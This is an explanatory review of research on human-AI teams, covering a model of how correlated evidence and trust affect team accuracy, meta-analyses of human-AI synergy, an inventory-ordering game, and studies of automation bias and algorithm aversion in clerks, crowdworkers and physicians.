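accuracy = Φ(r), where r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A))

The numerator is how far the total leans towards the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much the total varies from case to case. The last term under the root lowers the team's accuracy when the partners share evidence. It grows with the overlap, because misleading evidence that they share affects both of them. For a person or an AI alone, accuracy is Φ(√(τ/2)), so a person who is right 75% of the time has a capability τ of 0.91.

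The weights are ideal when α and β are both 1. A person who ignores the overlap (α = 0) gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β, however much their evidence overlaps. Neither weight is ever negative, so in this model the team never rejects an answer on which both partners agree, and all its gains come from cases where they disagree.

The model extends the one in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by the same group of researchers. The earlier paper defines the effect of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge minus the harm from using it badly. When the harm is larger, assistance makes people less accurate. The earlier paper scores numerical estimates by their squared error, while Kong and colleagues model choices between two answers and add partial awareness and trust.

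### Four cases

Take a person who is right 75% of the time and give her four different AIs.

| AI alone | Overlap | How she weighs the AI's evidence | Team | Team with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | Ideally | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| 80% | 0.6 | Ignores the overlap, full trust | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| 65% | 0.8 | Ignores the overlap, full trust | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 90% | 0.2 | Ignores the overlap, a quarter of full trust | 84.6% | 90.3% |

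In the second row, the person's capability is 0.91 and the AI's is 1.42. Both weights are 1 because the person ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully. The formula's numerator is 0.91 + 1.42 = 2.33, and its denominator is √(2 × (0.91 + 1.42 + 2 × 0.6 × 1.42)) = 2.84. The result is 0.82, and Φ(0.82) is 79.4%, so the team is more accurate than the person alone but not more accurate than the AI alone.

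Only the first team achieves synergy. The third does slightly worse than the person alone, and the fourth scores almost 10 points higher than the person alone but more than 5 points lower than the AI alone.

In the last column, even a person who weighs everything perfectly beats the better partner by at most 2.3 percentage points, and by 0.3 or less in three of the four cases. If what they know did not overlap, a person with 75% accuracy and an AI with 80% accuracy could reach 86.0% together. An overlap of 0.3 reduces the possible gain over the AI from 6.0 points to 2.3, and an overlap of 0.6 reduces it to 0.1, because the AI then already has nearly everything the person knows.

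Double-counting lowers the team's accuracy by only 0.7 points in each of the two middle rows. At full trust, a person who is right 75% of the time cannot fall below 73.8% in this model, whatever the AI's capability and the overlap. Accuracy could fall further only if the person gave the AI's evidence more weight than it deserves (β above 1), so correlation neglect is a poor explanation for large losses. Distrusting a strong AI can reduce accuracy far more. In the last row, full trust would have brought the team to 89.7%, even though the person ignores the overlap.

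Kong and colleagues derive how capable an AI must be before it helps someone who ignores the overlap, and when it becomes so capable that it does better alone. For the 75% person with full trust, their thresholds correspond to these accuracies:

| Overlap | AI accuracy at which the team beats both partners |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Anything above chance, up to 85.0% |
| 0.6 | 61.9% to 78.9% |
| 0.8 | 69.9% to 76.6% |
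| 1 | None; all three tie at 75% |

Below the range, the person does best alone, and above it, the AI does. At full trust, a weak AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds one half. Where it does harm, a more accurate AI can make the team slightly worse. With an overlap of 0.8, for example, replacing an AI that is 55% accurate with one that is 65% accurate lowers the team's accuracy from 74.8% to 74.5%, because the person counts more evidence twice.

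The right amount of trust therefore depends on the AI. If the person gave the 65% AI only half of full trust, the team would score 75.1%, no worse than she would alone. Giving a 90% AI half trust would lose much of the accuracy it could add. Training that simply tells staff to trust the AI more, or less, will be right for some systems and wrong for others.

In the model, if a person ignores even a small overlap, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than the team. A person with ideal weights never makes the AI's result worse, but she adds less as the AI improves. With an overlap of 0.1 and an AI that is right 95% of the time, a person who is right 75% of the time would raise accuracy to 95.2%. Whether a hospital should pay for those 0.2 percentage points depends on how serious the errors are.

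A more capable AI would bring more new evidence in total, but the overlap, the share of its evidence that the person already knows, need not fall. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI picks up additional evidence at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the share of the pool that the person already knows. The overlap changes if the pool changes. When a hospital starts to record consultations, for example, the AI becomes more accurate, but part of what it gains is evidence the doctor has already heard, such as the daughter's remark about the tablets. The researchers advise training AI to supply what people miss, which can improve the team even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

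### A test on real workers

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman published in 2025. In the original study, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each was randomly assigned one of two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. For their estimates, Kong and colleagues used the workers who recorded an answer and their confidence before seeing the AI's response, then answered again. They kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

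With AI assistance, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points (95% confidence interval 19.1 to 23.5). Compared with the AI alone, the result was less impressive:

| AI model | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | The AI alone does better |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | No clear difference |

The workers responded to the two AIs in much the same way. The larger gain with GPT-4o came almost entirely from its higher accuracy. This fits the model's main prediction that, if people's behaviour stays the same, a more capable AI takes a team from near synergy to a point where the person makes the result worse.

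The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. A second method gave 0.254, and other technical choices moved the figure between 0.22 and 0.37. Workers still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements because its evidence was so strong. The researchers calculated the strength of that evidence from how often the model got each question right in up to 50 attempts. On 62% of the answer pairs, the model was either always right or always wrong, and they capped the evidence at log odds of 5.3, or about 200 to 1. Workers who were "very confident" were right 79% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 1.3. The AI's strongest evidence still outweighed that when workers gave it about a quarter of its ideal weight.

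This also weakens the case for calling the workers irrational. They saw one response and had no record of the other 49 attempts. The model assumes that the AI's message conveys the full strength of its evidence, but a chatbot's text seldom does. Some of the estimated distrust may therefore reflect missing information.

Kong and colleagues tested how much better-judged trust would help by simulating a rule that settled disagreements between worker and AI. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still just below the AI alone. With Llama, accuracy under the rule was 1.4 points lower than with the workers' own decisions. The workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which seems to have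 helped more than knowing its record when the AI was weaker.

The test provides much less evidence about correlation neglect. The preferred estimates of overlap were low, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at such levels it hardly matters whether people allow for it. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. One method put workers' awareness of overlap at 0.315, and the other put it at 1, which is full awareness. The first method also gave much higher estimates of overlap, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reversed the order of the two models. The data are evidence against workers ignoring overlap completely, but they cannot show how much of it workers take into account. A better test would use a task with high overlap, such as a doctor and an AI reading the same X-ray. An experiment with radiologists is one reason economists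 suspect correlation neglect.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers a choice between two answers, but ChatBench questions have four options, so the researchers had to treat the three wrong ones as a single answer. The formula would then give accuracies of 84% for GPT-4o and 82% for Llama. The measured scores were 88.4% and 78.7%, and the researchers used those instead. The model's main results also assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand. In an extension of the model where one answer is much more common, as in screening for a rare disease, the range in which the team beats both partners narrows for people who ignore the overlap.

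The model also assumes that a person applies the same weights to every case. Clerks may trust an AI on pensions and distrust it on housing, or notice that a particular answer makes no sense. The Llama workers apparently did something like this. A linear rule with fixed weights cannot represent such case-by-case judgement, which is where Campagner and colleagues expect synergy to come from. The model also does not cover deferral, where a rule sends each case to either the person or the AI and nobody has to combine two opinions.

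Each partner in the model contributes only a summary of its evidence. When the 75% person and the 80% AI with an overlap of 0.3 combine their summaries in the best possible way, they are right 82.3% of the time. If they could share every piece of evidence and count each one once, they would be right 83.5% of the time. They could do better still in a conversation, where a clerk may mention a rule that leads the AI to look up a document neither had considered, and the two may reach an answer that neither had at the start. The model does not include such answers, although writing, programming and planning consist largely of producing them.

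## What do the experiments show when they are pooled?

ChatBench is one dataset, and a team that does worse than GPT-4o alone on physics questions might still do better than AI alone at reading X-rays. A meta-analysis estimates the typical result by averaging many experiments, with more weight given to the more precise ones. The results here are expressed as Hedges' g.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effects because many tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways. Their statistical model groups effects by experiment, so ten scores from the same participants don't count as ten experiments.

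On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If clerks' scores had a standard deviation of 12 files in 100, a team would get about 8 more files right than a clerk alone and about 3 fewer than the better partner alone.

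The average team also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, by 0.30, though the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. Teams can outperform both people alone and AI alone on average and still do worse than the better of the two, because which one is better varies between experiments. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons and the person in 121.

### Where teams gained and lost

| 2024 results | Effects | Team against person alone | Team against the better of the two |
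|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Decisions (choosing an option or giving a number) | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |

Where the person is stronger, the last two columns should agree, but they differ slightly because the model estimates both groups together. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the groups separately, both figures were 0.39.

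One suggested explanation is that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it, whereas people who struggle with a task, as with the fake hotel reviews, can't tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible but untested. The person also usually makes the final decision, which may contribute. A stronger person who starts from her own answer needs only a few good corrections to do better than either she or the AI would alone, while a weaker person has to change her mind often just to match the AI.

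The interval for creating content runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the experiments don't establish that these teams achieve synergy, only that they do better than teams making decisions (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues think they do better because writing or drawing includes routine work that an AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. But the advantage may also partly reflect that people were the stronger partner, since AI was weak at creating content at the time. Teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 on these tasks, compared with 0.22 on decisions.

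Two features that researchers had studied heavily, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, made no clear difference. Teams scored −0.25 against the better partner with explanations and −0.21 without. (Several p-values in the paper's supplement, including those for explanations, don't match their confidence intervals. The intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely.)

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

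Most systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. Its October 2026 successor, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, and AI agents do most of the work on it. Vaccaro and colleagues registered its selection criteria, search strategy and main analyses before running it.

| Stage | What the agents do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Follow citations to and from every paper already included | 15,495 records |
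| Screening | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checks titles and abstracts | 2,403 papers |
| Full-text review | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finds and reads each paper | 420 papers |
| Extraction | Astra records averages, standard deviations, group sizes and features of the experiment | 1,955 effects |

The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The pipeline reruns on a schedule, and each newly included paper becomes a starting point for the next search. Papers must be in English and peer-reviewed, and must measure people alone and people with AI. In 2024 they also had to measure the AI alone, but this is no longer required.

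Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The first result comes from 451 experiments and the second from 54, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much better the AI was. As in 2024, teams gained more over people alone when the AI was the stronger partner (p = 0.007). AI alone did much better than people at making decisions and about as well at creating content.

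The pattern therefore appears in two almost entirely different sets of experiments, one mostly from before generative AI, so the 2024 result is unlikely to be specific to the systems people were testing then. However, the same three researchers carried out both analyses with the same kind of statistical model, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Dividing the work

In the 2026 data, teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than other teams, relative both to people alone (p = 0.005) and to the better partner (p = 0.031).

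The 2024 analysis included only four effects of this kind, from three experiments. Their average was 0.22 relative to the better of the person or the model alone, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one experiment, physiotherapists reviewed a model's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on individual features. The model's assessments after this feedback were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the model alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and a person classified the rest. The team scored 84%, the person alone 67% and the model alone 75%. The third experiment used the summary-editing task, in which people working alone did best.

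Dividing the work between people and AI should help, because if each does a separate part, they don't have to settle the disagreements that make advised teams less accurate. But the pooled data don't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Researchers chose which experiments would divide it, and they probably chose tasks that split easily into parts. They may also have recruited different kinds of people for those experiments. For example, if experiments with divided work used more professionals, and professionals gain more from AI, divided work would look better even if it had no effect.

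Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately, so they could not remove such overlaps. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons. The more features researchers test, the more likely one is to look important by chance, and a standard correction for two tests would raise the p-value of 0.031 to 0.062. The same caution applies to explanations, which were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026 (p = 0.002) but not in 2024. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning similar people, with the same task and AI, to divide the work or decide together.

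### How much the averages can bear

The experiments differ so much that their average is a poor forecast for any single workplace, so a manager would still need to test her own team. I², the share of variation between results that sampling error can't explain, was 97.7% for the 2024 comparison with the better partner and 93.8% for the 2026 one. For the 2024 comparison, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly four in ten are positive. Similarly, 140 of the 315 observed effects (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy favoured the team.

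She also has to choose a partner beforehand, while the meta-analyses identify the better one after the scores are in. An organisation that had always chosen the AI would have picked the weaker partner in 121 of the 370 comparisons from 2024. Choosing the higher of two measured scores also tends to overstate the better partner's performance, because chance errors affect which score is higher. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points. The higher score will be about 1.1 points above their true level on average, so an equally good team will appear to be 1.1 points worse. This bias shrinks when one partner is clearly stronger, so it can explain little of the −0.54.

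The 54 experiments that measured AI alone in 2026 may not represent the other 397. Researchers can measure an AI alone only on tasks it can finish alone, and such tasks probably favour it. The loss of 0.35 could therefore be larger than the loss in work where the AI needs a person to supply information or act on the result.

Many participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. They accounted for 164 of the 370 effects in the 2024 analysis, which found no significant difference between their teams and others. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). The average may therefore understate how much employees gain from AI, though the other participants were not all professionals and the comparison has the same weakness as the one for divided work.

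Publication bias could instead inflate the gain over people alone, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.53. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. A method that estimates how many studies are missing found none in the 2026 analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this can't fully resolve the concern. For the comparison with the better partner, neither analysis found significant signs of publication bias. Journals would also be more likely to favour successful teams than failed ones, so publication bias is an unlikely source of the negative average.

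The agents also introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, checked another 30. Its decisions matched the agents' in 90% of cases at screening and 83% at full-text review, where the mismatches occurred because it could not open the paper. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or group sizes in the extracted data. But even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could contain them, and Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Wrongly rejected papers are harder to detect. If 1% of the 13,092 records the screening agent rejected were eligible, the analysis would be missing 131 papers, compared with the 420 it includes.

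The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Excluding the 8 of 54 experiments whose results were furthest from the model's predictions reduces the teams' loss against the better partner from 0.35 to 0.20. A similar exclusion reduces their gain over people alone from 0.53 to 0.45.

### Ordering stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a classroom game. The 69 participants ordered stock for three fashion products, using real sales figures from the retailer H&M. In each round they chose how many units to order, then saw how many customers came. Unsold stock cost money to hold, and customers who found the shelf empty did not return.

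A conventional optimisation tool recommended an order in every round. It calculates a target stock level:

target = expected demand until delivery + z × standard deviation of that demand

The value of z rises with the profit on a sale relative to the cost of holding an unsold unit. If the profit per unit is four times the weekly holding cost, z is 0.84. With immediate delivery and demand that averages 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 25, the target is then 121 units. The tool subtracts the stock on hand and on its way, caps the result and recommends an order of that size. It assumes that demand is stable and that every order arrives.

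A language model could read the tool's recommendation, the product description and the date, and then propose its own order. Each participant played three products, each under a different, randomly assigned arrangement, though some did not finish all three. A score of 1 means selling to every customer without ever holding leftover stock.

| Who orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.376 |
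| Person, advised by the tool | 0.466 |
| Model, advised by the tool | 0.482 |
| Model, advised by the tool, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the tool and the model | 0.534 |

The last arrangement beat the better baseline by about 10% (0.534 against 0.484, p = 0.0001). The baseline is slightly above the 0.482 in the table because the researchers calculated it for each product before averaging. Even the "person alone" had the optimisation tool, so the experiment included no unaided people and measures what a language model adds to a person with conventional software.

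An average gain like this can arise even if nobody working with the AI outperforms both the AI alone and themselves alone. Suppose an AI scores 50, half the people score 40 and the other half 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the people's average rises from 50 to 55. That is also above the AI's score, although each person has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

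To test for this, Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of team scores with the distribution of individual baselines. A person's baseline is the higher of their score without the model and the model's own score. If 80% of the baselines are at or below 0.5 but only 20% of the team scores are, at least 60% of people must have scored above their baseline when working with the model. The largest gap between the two distributions put this minimum at 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers. With only about 20 people per product and arrangement, chance can produce a gap of 10 to 20 points, so only the swimwear result is clear. The swimwear is also the only product with a clearly positive average gain over individual baselines. The estimated average gain for the blazer was slightly negative.

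The game's records suggest where people helped. Participants departed from the model's advice most after sudden jumps in demand. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived, but the tool still counted them as stock on its way and so recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants ordered more than it proposed. These are the same kinds of judgement that the model used to improve on the tool. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model reason in similar ways, but that their mistakes differ enough for each to catch the other's.

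This game differs from the usual advice experiment in four ways. The person and the model were almost equally good, which in theory gives the best chance of synergy. Participants saw what happened after each order, so they could discover that the model had missed a lost delivery. They could adjust an order by a few units, whereas in a yes-or-no task they could only have accepted or rejected the advice. They also saw the model's written reasons beside a second recommendation from the tool, so a difference between the two could alert them to a doubtful case.

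The researchers did not vary these features one by one, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Human involvement was not enough by itself, since the score when participants only gave guidance every four rounds was no higher than the model's score without them. The participants were also a class playing a game with three products, and a stronger model might have left them less to correct.

### If the AI gets stronger

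The 2024 split by strength suggests that as AI improves and overtakes people on more tasks, those tasks will move from the group where teams gained 0.46 to the group where they lost 0.54. This is an inference, because the two groups contain different tasks and different people, and the meta-analysis did not follow one task while its AI improved. ChatBench comes closer to measuring the effect because it randomly gave workers a stronger or a weaker model. Its results fit the forecast, but it is one dataset with two old models.

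The results by year fit the forecast less well. Compared with the better partner, teams scored −0.56 in experiments published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, while AI was improving. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a possible sign of progress and suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that produce synergy. The −0.35 for generative AI does not continue the rise, but it comes from different systems and tasks, so the figures don't form a single trend.

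The models used in the experiments are also almost certainly older than those now extracting the data for *AutoAnalysis*, because running a study and getting it through peer review takes many months. A newer model raises the AI-alone score at once, but the team's score depends on how people respond. If they overrule the AI as often as before, the team will probably fall further behind it. If they almost always defer to it, the loss will shrink towards zero, but so will any chance of synergy. The pooled results don't show which response is more common with current models.

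One reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper expected that, as technology advances, teams would rarely beat whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, partly because researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer still expected people to keep supervising AI, because even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Neither meta-analysis reports a separate result for rare, serious errors. The 2024 analysis also left out any task that either people or AI could not do alone, because it required a score for each working alone.

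## Why do people follow wrong advice and ignore right advice?

Two clerks who use the same AI can make opposite mistakes. One approves a draft that misstates a claimant's income, and the other rejects a correct draft because the AI got a similar file wrong last month. The same clerk may make both mistakes in one morning. Researchers have studied the first mistake, over-reliance, for longer because it worried designers of cockpits and control rooms well before chatbots existed.

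### Silence and wrong recommendations

According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias, and the idea comes from aviation. Skitka and colleagues distinguished two errors people make when a warning system fails. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when she acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a benefits clerk makes an omission error if she accepts a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm, and a commission error if she rejects a valid claim because the software recommended rejecting it.

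Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little when it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, an operator who adjusts three pumps by hand will look less often at a fourth that runs itself.

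Complacent people check too little of the information in front of them, while people with automation bias give the AI's advice too much weight. A clerk may read the whole file attentively and still defer to the AI's conclusion. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link missing advice with complacency and wrong advice with automation bias. The match is loose, since a complacent clerk can also sign a wrong recommendation without reading it. A manager who finds the error later can't tell from the file whether the clerk skimmed it or read it all and deferred to the AI. A lighter workload would probably help in the first case but do little in the second.

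In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and its opposite "disuse". They list workload and the system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it, but warn that individuals differ so much that their behaviour is hard to predict.

### Fewer errors, fewer caught

People have less reason to check a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 drafts written by an AI that is right 90% of the time, and she catches 70% of the errors. When the AI becomes more reliable, she relaxes and catches only 30%.

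| AI accuracy | Errors in 100 drafts | Share she catches | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 95% | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the AI is right 99% of the time, the office misses 0.7 errors instead of 3, although each remaining error is much less likely to be caught. At 95%, it misses slightly more than with the poorer AI. With these catch rates, the AI has to be right more than about 95.7% of the time for its higher accuracy to make up for the lost attention.

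Some of that lost attention is reasonable. If each draft takes two minutes to check, the clerk spends 200 minutes on 100 drafts. She catches one error for every 29 minutes of checking with the 90% AI, and one for every 11 hours with the 99% AI. She might well do more good on other work, unless the errors are very serious. But she usually has to guess how reliable the AI is, and her guess may be wrong for the kind of file in front of her.

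The catch rates in the table are invented, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua observed the assumed behaviour in an experiment with recruiters. Those given a better AI paid less attention than those given a worse one.

### What people fail to catch

Checking also takes effort, and people may avoid it by agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Each worker judged ten suggestions. The first three were either all right or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

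Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. The extra work made them more willing to accept suggestions, right or wrong, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase in wrong figures accepted. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work than without it (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. The extra work would still be a bad idea in an office where missing an error is worse than making a needless correction.

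How often workers caught an error depended far more on its type:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Only 21% of workers recognised one suggestion as correct, because doing so took some knowledge of emissions accounting. People who lack the relevant knowledge can't catch an error, however carefully they look. Workers spent as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. Beck and colleagues suspect that the workers were already doing their best. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many missed errors came from trusting the AI and how many from the difficulty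 of the task.

The quality of the AI's first three suggestions had no effect on how people treated the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that people relax as soon as an AI looks reliable. However, three suggestions are a short track record, and workers who missed the early errors had no reason to distrust the AI.

The workers' attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had given their views on AI and automation in a survey. Those who liked AI missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

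### Doctors who had been warned

Professional knowledge and training in AI don't prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional sources and were free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

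A random half of the participants received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the cases appeared in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to then scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

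| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw gaps are smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points, but all these figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't have misled participants who didn't consult it, so the loss was presumably even larger among those who did.

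The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm done when physicians dropped a correct diagnosis with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Everyone received the training, so the trial also can't show whether it helped.

Other studies suggest that some of the loss is real harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. Correct advice raised the chances of a right decision about tenfold, though that figure probably refers to odds. An older pooled analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

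Why physicians with this training still followed the errors is less clear. NEJM Clinician calls the problem a "fluency trap". People often judge a colleague's competence partly by how clearly the colleague explains things, and a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as clearly as a right one. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists other possible causes, including cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool, and diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less answerable for a decision they share. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* likewise describes clinicians inappropriately transferring responsibility to the system. Limited time may also have contributed. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, and the review of medical education reports that people defer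 more when an output is harder to verify.

These explanations are plausible, but the trial tested none of them. Testing them would require, for example, giving some physicians the same error in clumsy prose, or telling some that they alone would be held responsible for the diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in a trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

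### Meeting the AI halfway

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology staff using a working model that made real errors, rather than errors planted by researchers. Nearly all the participants were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate beside the image. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, because many came from collections it had not been trained on.

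One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of the assisted estimates, which the paper reports as its automation bias rate. An earlier review found similar rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

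The 7% understates how easily a wrong AI can sway an expert, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so a wrong AI could not have overturned a correct judgement. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would have switched from a correct to an incorrect judgement on a second attempt anyway.

The experts' estimates still got closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI, and with the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2. To see how AI can improve the average while spoiling more right answers than it rescues, it helps to measure how far people move towards advice:

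weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the truth is 22%. If she settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 0.5, and her estimate is now on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. Averaging two imperfect estimates is a sensible way to reduce the typical error, but it will sometimes move a correct estimate across a threshold. The experts in this study roughly averaged the two estimates rather than trusting the AI blindly. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44.

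Under the time pressure of a countdown, staff moved their answers further towards the AI's, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a related measure of reliance. The number of right answers overturned by the AI's advice was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown (27.8 points from the truth, against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be chance. More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a second opinion is reassuring.

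### Right advice that people ignore

Pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong. That reluctance preserves wrong estimates as well as correct ones, so a hospital that measures only how often staff follow bad advice will miss how often they reject good advice.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named one form of ignoring right advice "algorithm aversion". As Beck and colleagues summarise the finding, people turn against an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even when it does better than people overall. This is partly reasonable, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on similar files. But suppose a clerk who is right 75% of the time stops using an AI that is right 90% of the time because she saw it make a mistake. She will get 15 fewer answers right in every 100 cases.

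In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people in these experiments gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45, compared with the 0.30 or so that people typically give to advice in general. The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people react to a visible error, while Logg and colleagues studied how much weight people give to an algorithm's advice.

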